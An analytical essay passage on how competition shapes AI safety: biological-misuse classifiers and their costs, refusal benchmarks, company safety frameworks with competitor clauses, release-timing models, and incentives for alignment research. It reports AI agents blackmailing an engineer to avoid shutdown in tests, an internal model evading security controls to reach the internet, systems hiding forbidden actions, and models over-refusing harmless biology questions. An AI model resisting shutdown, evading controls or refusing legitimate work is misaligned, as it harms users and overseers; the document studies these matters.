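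## Safeguards against biological misuse

Safeguards that stop an AI model from helping someone make a biological weapon are almost purely third-party safety. The developer pays for the extra computing, frustrates customers by blocking some harmless questions, and may lose some of those customers to rivals. A developer that cared only about sales would seem to have no reason to add these safeguards.

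Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that multiple companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, though few laws required this. The companies did so after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### How the filters work and what they cost

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds them. Staff write rules that, for example, allow a recipe for mustard but forbid one for mustard gas. An AI model then writes many example conversations, some allowed and some forbidden, and the classifier learns from these. Anthropic also trains it on ordinary questions so that it learns not to flag them. When a classifier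 flags a conversation, the system blocks the answer or passes the request to a less capable model.

Anthropic's prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. The version the company announced in February 2025 added 23.7% to computing costs. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but that increase could have been due to chance.

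In May 2025 Anthropic put classifiers into regular use with Claude Opus 4 as part of the stronger protections described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections under its own policy. It adopted them as a precaution and to refine them before it had to rely on them.

The computation required then fell sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. The first redesign checked each answer together with the request that led to it, which protected better but took 50% more computation than the old system. The second step used a lightweight classifier to screen all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to a classifier that needs more computation. Together with newer underlying models, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The third step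 replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while composing an answer. The finished system uses less than a fortieth as much computation as the first redesign.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Opus 4. The first version added 23.7%, but the drop probably overstates the improvement a little, because Anthropic tested that version on a smaller model, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the computing of a larger model. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

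An average of 0.05% also doesn't show who gets refused. Most customers never ask about viruses, while a virologist may do so all day. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to a weaker model. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic still diverted work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

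Developers can recover some of these sales by checking who the customer is. Anthropic's verification program gives life scientists looser safeguards on several models. In September 2026, the company released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions. OpenAI runs a similar program for selected institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers. Vetting costs money too, and it excludes scientists whose institutions don't qualify.

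### What other developers do

Companies describe their safeguards in different ways, so a common test is more useful for comparing them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 biology questions written by fifteen specialists. A model open to the general public should refuse 398 of the questions and answer the other 144, which are harmless but often borderline. The researchers asked each question ten times and recorded whether the model gave the substance of what was requested, but not whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone do harm.

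The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of dangerous questions. When the researchers retested four leading models in July, three had changed since May.

| Model | Developer | Dangerous questions refused, May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 67.2% | 52.3% |

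Google seems to have added a filter outside the model between May and July, since none of Gemini's refusals came from Google's servers in May and almost all did in July. Google had judged this model to be below its own threshold for critical danger but applied safeguards as a precaution.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused less often. The best of them, a model from OpenAI, refused 47%. Among Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 refused about 33%, and recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot refused less than 30%. An older model from Meta also refused less than 30%. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse but can't check requests made on other people's computers.

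*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, reports results from October and early November. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous questions. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while most other models' rates held steady.

Opus 5.5's caution also hurt customers with legitimate questions. On October 29 it answered only 37.3% of the harmless questions, whereas most of the 52 models in the original study answered more than 98%. A week later it answered 56.7%, while its refusals of dangerous questions had barely changed.

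### Research that makes a safeguard cheaper

That improvement also has commercial value. Anthropic sells to drug companies and in 2026 launched Claude Science, a product for researchers, so its models become easier to sell when they block fewer harmless questions. Once a developer is committed to a safeguard, research that makes it cheaper or more precise raises profit like any other improvement, and escape competition can apply.

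Suppose it costs $100 a month to run a model for a large customer, and a safeguard adds $24. Two equal developers are committed to the safeguard and compete until each charges $124 and makes no profit. One then cuts the cost of the safeguard to $1. It can charge just under $124, win the customer and make a profit of almost $23 a month. As in the bank example, the gain would be smaller if the two had been colluding, because each would already have been making a profit.

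If the rival has no safeguard, its costs are only $100. Suppose customers will pay $10 more for the careful developer's model because it is better in other ways. With the expensive safeguard, the developer can't sell its model, because its costs are $124 and customers will pay only $110. With the cheap safeguard, it earns $9. The commitment matters because the developer would earn $10 without any safeguard and would need no research. But the research also makes the commitment easier to keep, since dropping the safeguard would now earn the developer only $1 more instead of $10.

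But competition encourages only part of this work. Customers notice when a filter blocks a harmless question, and the developer notices the computing bill, but neither notices a missed dangerous request unless someone tests the filter or an attack follows. A developer under pressure could save money by loosening the filter and describe the result as greater precision. Independent tests such as BioTIER help because they measure both kinds of error. Between May and July, the share of dangerous questions that Gemini refused rose by 28 percentage points, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two points, so developers can sometimes reduce one kind of error without greatly increasing the other.

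It is also unclear how much rivalry motivated Anthropic's research. A monopolist would want to save the same computing costs, and Anthropic published its method, which makes it easier for rivals to copy. A company mainly interested in a cost advantage would have kept the method secret.

### No encouragement and active erosion

In the car model, competition gives developers no extra reason to protect outsiders when buyers don't care about harm to others. Showing that competition makes developers protect outsiders less than they otherwise would requires a further reason, because a safeguard that earned nothing under weak competition may cost no more under strong competition. People who worry about competition often conflate these two claims.

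Losing customers could give a developer a reason to weaken its safeguards. Suppose 1,000 biologists each bring in $5,000 of profit a year. If they have few alternatives and 5% leave because a safeguard blocks their questions, the developer loses $250,000 a year. If rivals arrive and 30% would leave, the loss rises to $1.5 million. But rivals also push down prices. If profit per customer falls to $800, losing 300 customers costs $240,000, slightly less than before the rivals arrived. Whether competition erodes the safeguard depends on whether departures rise proportionally more than profit per customer falls.

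The BioTIER results don't show a steady erosion of safeguards. Google's models refused roughly 9% to 12% of the dangerous questions in the Gemini 2.5 generation and 45% to 54% in the next. OpenAI's refusal rates rose from 11–26% for the GPT-4 series to 47–73% for most of the GPT-5 series. But newer models know more biology, which gave developers more reason for caution, and refusals might have risen faster with less competition. The later declines at OpenAI and xAI are consistent with erosion, but Google's refusal rate rose in the same weeks and the same market. Some safety frameworks could lead to erosion more directly, because they let a developer relax its safeguards if rivals do less.

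Better evidence would come from comparing a model's refusals before and after an equally capable but more permissive rival appeared, much as the New York study compared emissions-testing stations with more and fewer neighbors.

### When competition leaves conduct alone

The balance between losing more customers and earning less from each is central to Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that competition usually makes no difference to ethical conduct. In their model, a firm chooses its price and also how ethically to behave, a, which here can stand for the strength of a safeguard. The safeguard costs c(a) per customer and annoys each customer by an amount worth φ(a) in money. It spares outsiders harm worth W(a) per customer, and the owner values a dollar of that benefit at α dollars. The owner strengthens the safeguard until

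αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a),

where each term is the change caused by a slightly stronger safeguard. Nothing in the equation depends on how many customers the firm has or how readily they switch.

Suppose that, for each customer, a safeguard costs the firm 10 cents, causes 20 cents' worth of annoyance and prevents $1 of expected harm, which the owner values at 40 cents. The firm can cut its price by 20 cents to make up for the annoyance, so no customer has a reason to leave. It then gives up 30 cents per customer in total, but the owner values the harm prevented at 40 cents. The safeguard is therefore worthwhile whatever the number of customers or the profit margin, as long as the firm can afford it.

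The result holds only if prices can change freely and if both the cost of good conduct and the good the owner believes that conduct does grow in proportion to sales. AI companies only partly meet these conditions.

Prices for business customers are flexible, but free chatbots have a fixed price, as New York's emissions tests do. Competition can therefore weaken a safeguard that users dislike. The effect should be small for most free users, because they seldom ask anything that a biology filter would block.

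The computing cost of a classifier grows with use, as the argument requires, but developers pay for the research behind it in advance. If that research costs $20 million, that is 20 cents per customer for a developer with 100 million customers and $1 for a developer with 20 million. Splitting the market among more companies therefore makes a safeguard harder to justify. As the computing cost shrinks toward 1%, research becomes a larger share of the total cost, so the requirement that costs grow with use fits classifiers less well than it did in 2025.

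The benefit doesn't grow with sales either, since the danger comes from a handful of users. Suppose an owner would pay $30 million a year to keep its model from aiding an attack, however many customers it has. A safeguard that costs 30 cents per customer is worth having with 50 million customers, when it costs $15 million, but not with 200 million, when it costs $60 million. Dewatripont and Tirole consider a similar case, in which owners care about the act itself, not its scale. Competition then improves conduct if it reduces each firm's sales and worsens it if it increases them. When more rivals mean fewer sales for each firm, the research is therefore harder to pay for, but the running costs are easier to justify.

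Rivals' conduct also matters, although the model assumes that the harm from each sale depends only on the seller's. A price cut may keep ordinary customers, but it won't keep a would-be attacker whose request the developer has refused. If another model gives the same help, the refusal prevents little harm. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and concludes that even the strongest closed safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are available. An owner who cares about results may therefore see less reason to pay for safeguards once rivals stop paying for them.

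An experiment that Dewatripont and Tirole describe suggests that people reason this way. Participants could take €10 or give it up to save a mouse. When the mouse would survive only if all eight people in a group gave up the money, participants were much more likely to take it than those who decided alone.

### The exception for highly ethical suppliers

Dewatripont and Tirole's result also has an exception, which is that a firm much more scrupulous than its rivals may be unable to afford its safeguards. In the example, the safeguard costs 30 cents per customer. If the firm would otherwise earn $1 per customer, it can pay for the safeguard and keep 70 cents. But if a rival without the safeguard has driven that profit down to 20 cents, the firm would lose 10 cents per customer and has to weaken the safeguard or close. As competition becomes extreme and buyers prefer less ethical conduct, every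 firm in the model ends up behaving like the least ethical profit-seeking one.

A study of American hospitals that Dewatripont and Tirole cite offers some support. It found that competition from for-profit hospitals led nonprofit ones to put more weight on financial results, including in decisions about managers' pay. They also cite counterevidence from a laboratory market in which sellers set prices and chose between a cheap, polluting product and a more expensive clean one. More competition did not reduce the concern participants showed for the people harmed by pollution.

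*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) argues that markets pass on moral values imperfectly, so firms do too little good even when some suppliers are highly ethical, and that competition then helps less ethical suppliers drive out the more ethical ones.

The range of refusals in BioTIER suggests that AI developers differ widely in how much they value biological safeguards or how dangerous they think their models are. The exception could apply when developers differ in this way. So far, competition doesn't seem to threaten the most cautious developer's business as a whole. Anthropic's models refuse the most, and its revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. A safeguard that adds 1% to computing costs is unlikely to bankrupt a company growing at that rate. The pressure could be much greater in the market for AI in drug research, where a refusal can make a product useless.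 If a rival offered an equally good model that answered virologists' questions, Anthropic would have to make its filters more precise, verify more customers, loosen its rules or give up some of that market.

Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that governments should not respond by weakening competition. They favor making firms' conduct more visible and changing how strongly firms pursue profit, for example through legal forms that let managers put a social purpose ahead of returns.

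### Private reasons to act anyway

A developer might want some protection against biological misuse even if its owners cared nothing for outsiders. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, employees and investors can also care about the harm. If 5,000 employees would each accept $10,000 a year less to work for a company they consider responsible, a safeguard that earned their approval would save the company $50 million a year. This incentive survives even extreme competition because, unlike the owner's conscience, it lowers the company's costs. Skilled AI researchers can choose among employers, which probably gives their views more influence than those of workers in most industries.

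Governments can suddenly punish developers for weak safeguards. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic couldn't reliably identify foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone. The company said the government was responding to a report from Amazon researchers that Fable 5's safeguards had failed in cybersecurity. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of about $1.3 billion a week, losing a tenth of sales would cost about $130 million a week. The case did not involve biology, but a developer could reasonably expect similar treatment if a biological safeguard failed.

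Such penalties are hard to predict, and the legal duties behind them are limited. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company acted voluntarily in all five cases it described, and that no legal safeguards would otherwise have stopped the work. The European Union has had rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and Marshall and colleagues expect them to push developers toward more formal risk assessments.

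Lawsuits after an attack would give developers another reason to be careful, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage and a safeguard lowers its annual probability by one in 10,000. The safeguard is worth $100 million a year to society. A developer with $200 billion in assets could lose at most that much in court, so lowering the risk is worth at most $20 million a year to the developer. It would be worth less if victims had trouble proving that the model made a difference. Tougher competition would widen the gap if it left developers with fewer assets.

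The developer's staff and owners could also be among the victims, but any one company's share of the total harm would be tiny. The commercial damage would fall more heavily on the developer, because customers might leave and governments might shut down the model involved. Governments might also restrict every other developer, including those with strong safeguards. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful, which may be part of why Anthropic gave away a cheaper method of safeguarding models.

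## Release decisions and company safety frameworks

The idea that a safeguard achieves less when rivals lack one also appears in several developers' safety frameworks. These are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it applies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is a study of these policies for GovAI, a London nonprofit that researches AI governance. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published a safety framework, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had indicated that they judge the risk from their own models partly by comparison with competitors' models.

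### Permission to follow a careless rival

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic itself would add little to the risk. If it did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

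Other companies used vaguer language. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of some protections would depend on whether others in the field adopted them. It dropped that line in September but still allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than poorly secured models already available to the public. Meta treats a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this would exempt any model if a rival's model already had the same dangerous abilities, though Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the rule.

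The argument for these clauses is that matching a careless rival adds little risk. If nine out of ten attackers whom one model refuses would switch to another, the safeguard prevents only a tenth of the harm it would prevent if every developer had it, but it costs just as much. Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitively appealing. They also suggest that companies may worry about falling behind competitors, although none of the frameworks gives this as a reason.

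The argument works only for some kinds of harm. For misuse, it requires that attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. Harm from ordinary errors, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people who use weakly protected models, so a second careless developer adds to it. A second poorly protected model also adds to the risk that a model might escape human control. If each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

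A developer also has to judge its rival's model from outside. Anthropic was unsure how dangerous even its own Claude Opus 4 was, and companies keep some of their safeguards secret. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is also hard to check because, according to the forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company's standards for safeguards don't make clear how much assurance is enough.

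Even if every judgment were accurate, each company could cite another to justify weakening its safeguards. Suppose six companies do so in turn, and each change raises total risk by 5%, which seems too little to matter. Together they raise it by 34%. Safeguards could also weaken suddenly if one careless developer gave all the others an excuse at once. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it cites would limit the decline, but only while that rival's safeguards held steady. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

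Developers have some reason not to use these clauses. A company that adopts a safeguard and later drops it because a rival has none may struggle to convince a court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model was the first to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk and required stronger safeguards for its release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By then the company had begun revising its policy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

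### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its rivals were doing. The company has since changed how much this commitment depends on what its rivals do.

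| Policy | What Anthropic promised | How rivals' conduct could change it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Looser limits only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | The same | Possibly weaker safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | To carry out plans it expects to achieve whatever rivals do | Delays if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals are careful |

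Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite. Governments had done less than it hoped, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections that later models could need. For example, RAND researchers had concluded that security against the most capable governments' hackers was not yet possible. Anthropic also argued that a careful developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

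Testing had also proved too slow. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not conclude from those tests that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available. The company had faced a similar problem in 2024, when it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly.

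The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay highly capable models in two situations. Such models are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement ends if Anthropic loses its lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

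That does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it may still pause in such a race, but it no longer promises to. Anthropic's duty to wait can end when a rival catches up, so tougher competition can directly reduce the caution that the policy requires.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it favors honesty about a company's constraints over promises the company won't keep. This is reasonable, but Anthropic replaced the old promise before any model required safeguards that the company could not provide, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped while its rivals continued.

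### When firms release too early

A firm that pauses may let a rival get ahead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model the choice of whether to pause over two periods in *AI Safety and Competition*. Their model begins with a single firm whose AI system is either safe or, with probability λ, has a flaw that causes a catastrophe once people use it. In each period, a safe system earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C. A flawed system causes damage of D, of which the firm pays L.

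The firm can release the system immediately, find out from experience whether it is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't. Or it can spend the first period testing. A safe system always passes the test, and a flawed one fails with probability β.

For one period, the firm's expected profit from releasing an untested system is

E = (1 − λ) − λL,

and the expected benefit to society is (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD. Dividing the second expression by 1 + C gives (1 − λ) − λD/(1 + C). This is the same as the firm's profit if

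L = D/(1 + C).

The division works for any release date, so a single firm with this liability releases its system exactly when society would want it to. Suppose a safe system earns the firm $1 billion and gives consumers another $3 billion, while a flawed one does $12 billion of damage. The firm receives a quarter of the benefit, so the right liability is a quarter of the damage, or $3 billion. A firm that had to pay the full $12 billion would be too cautious.

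Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. If both firms release in the same period, they split the market equally. If one releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k, greater than half, after the other arrives. It might keep this advantage because data from its users improve its system, or because customers find switching costly. The firms' risks may also be related, since developers build their systems in similar ways. If ρ measures this similarity, from 0 for unrelated risks to 1 for identical ones, the probability that both systems are safe is

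μ = (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

Suppose that tests are perfect, λ is 30% and the firms face the $3 billion liability from the example. Releasing an untested system then loses an average of $200 million in the first period and reveals nothing that a test would not. The two firms would earn the most together if both waited. But a firm that releases early can expect a later gain of

G = δμ(k − ½),

where δ is the weight it gives to the second period. If G is more than $200 million, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If G is between $100 million and $200 million, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, because they would then share the market and each would lose only $100 million in the first period. Choi and colleagues attribute this second kind of rush to the fear of missing out.

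The table applies the formula with δ = 1.

| First firm's later market share (k) | Gain and outcome with unrelated risks (ρ = 0) | Gain and outcome with identical risks (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $49 million; both wait | $70 million; both wait |
| 70% | $98 million; both wait | $140 million; both wait or both rush |
| 80% | $147 million; both wait or both rush | $210 million; both rush |

Similar technology makes a rush more likely because a head start is valuable only if both systems are safe. If the rival's system is flawed, the rival never enters the market, so there is nobody to stay ahead of. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, both are safe 49% of the time when their risks are unrelated and 70% of the time when their risks are identical.

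If both firms rush, neither gets a head start, and each ends up $100 million worse off than if both had waited. Society as a whole loses $800 million, even though the liability would have been exactly right for a single firm. Raising the liability to $3.8 billion would stop the rush in the bottom right of the table, but with imperfect tests, liability that high could also discourage releases that would benefit society. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making firms' technology less similar. They also see a case for regulating releases directly based on risk, because governments have few ways to make either change.

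### When firms wait for each other

Rivalry can also make firms too slow. Suppose the risks are identical, tests catch only 85% of flaws, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. One firm's release now shows both whether their systems are safe, which testing can't fully do. The table gives a firm's expected profit over the two periods, with the other numbers unchanged.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
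|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | $250 million | $220 million |
| Firm waits | $280 million | $225 million |

A firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, because it can watch the other system and enter the market only if that system is safe. Both firms therefore wait and earn $225 million each, although each would earn $250 million if both released now. A larger first-mover advantage would make them less willing to wait.

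Choi and colleagues also find that as the probability of a flaw rises, the usual outcome changes from firms releasing prematurely to firms releasing early too rarely. When the probability is high enough, neither firm releases early, and they would make the same choice if they coordinated.

Early release is useful here only because the firm can withdraw a flawed system after one period, which limits the damage. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and it might not be able to recall one that has escaped its control. In such cases the developer learns about the flaw too late to withdraw the model, so the argument against waiting is much weaker.

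The main version of the model also leaves out price competition and treats the probability of a flaw as fixed, so firms choose when to release but not how much to spend on making a system safer. It therefore can't show how rivalry affects safety research in general, but it does suggest that a close race might encourage research into faster testing. If a test takes six weeks instead of twelve, a developer that insists on testing gives up less of its lead. Like a cheaper biological filter, faster testing has commercial value only to a developer committed to the safeguard.

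### Copying a document and copying a safeguard

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that careful developers also lead their rivals to raise their standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition can also lower standards. His account describes a plausible way for safety to benefit a company, but he gives no figures, and Anthropic's strategy depends on the claim.

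The spread of safety frameworks fits the claim. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI published its first later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But companies had other reasons to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released their first frameworks in February 2025, in time for a deadline companies had accepted at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

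Companies may also have copied the weaker parts of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own competitor clauses within about six months of Anthropic broadening its clause in October 2024. If the timing of the first frameworks is evidence that Anthropic led other companies to raise their safety standards, the timing of these clauses is equally good evidence that it led them to lower those standards. Both changes could instead reflect pressures that all the companies faced.

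Companies can publish a framework easily, so the spread of expensive safeguards is a better test of whether there is a race to the top. Anthropic points out that some other companies now use classifiers against biological weapons, as it has since May 2025. But Google seems to have added its outside filter only in mid-2026, after Anthropic had made such filters cheap. OpenAI's and xAI's refusal rates were falling at the time. This looks more like some companies gradually adopting a cheap technique than a general race to the top.

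OpenAI has taken on a larger cost, but for a different reason. Constantin reported that in August 2026 it introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing involved. This followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both. The incident alone could have made OpenAI more careful, without a rival's example.

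*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident prompted this decision. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend.

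Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on better ones. These steps go further than publishing a policy. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

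*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This is weak evidence that caution pays, since investors may have been reacting to other news, or to the chance that Congress would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

It is too early to know if those rivals will follow. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day that proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. But OpenAI's delay had come two months earlier, so Anthropic's delay could not have inspired it. Google DeepMind had just credited its latest Gemini model's progress to self-improvement, the kind of research that Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow.

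Anthropic's own policy makes imitation depend on cost. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, provided it can do so at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's. The policy doesn't necessarily require Anthropic to delay a model until it succeeds. In the same essay, Amodei goes beyond setting an example and asks Congress for rules that would make every frontier developer slow down.

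## Alignment research inside competing companies

Anthropic delayed its next model partly to gain time for alignment research. How much a developer earns from such research depends on the type of work. A training method that makes an agent behave better improves the product immediately, but work on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's may earn nothing for years, and most of its benefit would go to people other than the developer and its customers.

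Outsiders cannot easily tell how much effort a company puts into each kind of safety work, because the same people may do both. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, describes a single team that both studies the risks of future models and develops Claude's personality.

### What each kind of research earns

Better training is the easiest kind of alignment research to sell, as InstructGPT showed in 2022. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a newer case at Anthropic. The researchers tested models acting as agents at a fictional company, where a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. No business wants an agent that might do this, so customers would pay for training that prevents it.

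The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in situations very similar to the test, but this reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data were conversations in which a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

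Training on near-copies also failed to reduce misbehavior in separate audits, even though it improved the test score. Anthropic used some of this training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training. A buyer who saw only the blackmail scores couldn't have told the two methods apart, so competition for a good score would have rewarded both.

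Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior by examining its internal calculations, earns money less directly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) suggested in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study for the think tank IAPS, that this research could help companies design more useful models and attract skilled researchers. Interpretability has also saved money, since the probe that made Anthropic's biological filter so cheap reads the main model's internal numbers.

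Two rival companies have moved their interpretability research toward nearer-term goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and turned to problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team made a similar change, from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work likely to improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months.

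Lindsey gives safety reasons for this focus on short-term work, though commercial pressure could also explain it. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss problems. Much of this short-term work still protects people outside the companies.

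Tests for deception can cost a company money. A bad result may delay a release, alarm customers or help show in court that the company knew about a danger. Delaney and colleagues raised the last two concerns about "model organisms", which are simple models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem. Companies also have a reason to design tests that are easy to pass. But a developer that lets agents work on its own code would be among the first harmed by a deceptive agent. Sales alone do not easily explain why Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms.

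Research on far more capable systems produces the least that a developer can sell today. A method that would be worth $100 million to a developer in five years, when models are capable enough to need it, is worth about $62 million now at 10% interest. If the developer has only a one-in-three chance of still being at the frontier by then, the value drops to about $21 million. Tougher competition lowers that chance and so discourages long-term research, even research that customers would eventually pay for. Faster progress has the opposite effect. If the developer would need the method in two years and had a two-in-three chance of still being at the frontier, the method would be worth about $55 million now.

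### Whether success carries over

Companies would have a commercial reason to work on the larger problem if the methods that improve today's products also worked on much more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues report some encouraging results. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also persisted through later stages of training.

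But they experimented mainly on Anthropic's smaller models, and they write that aligning superintelligent AI "is still an unsolved problem". Their audits couldn't rule out that Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own in some situation. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because one method can generalize better than another and still generalize poorly.

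In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher posting as evhub (2025) judged most current models to be fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. This difference matters for incentives because a developer can earn most of the money available from alignment by making its models behave well in the situations customers encounter. Customers don't encounter models capable enough to escape human control, so the developer loses no sales by neglecting how such models would behave.

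### Safety scores that track capability

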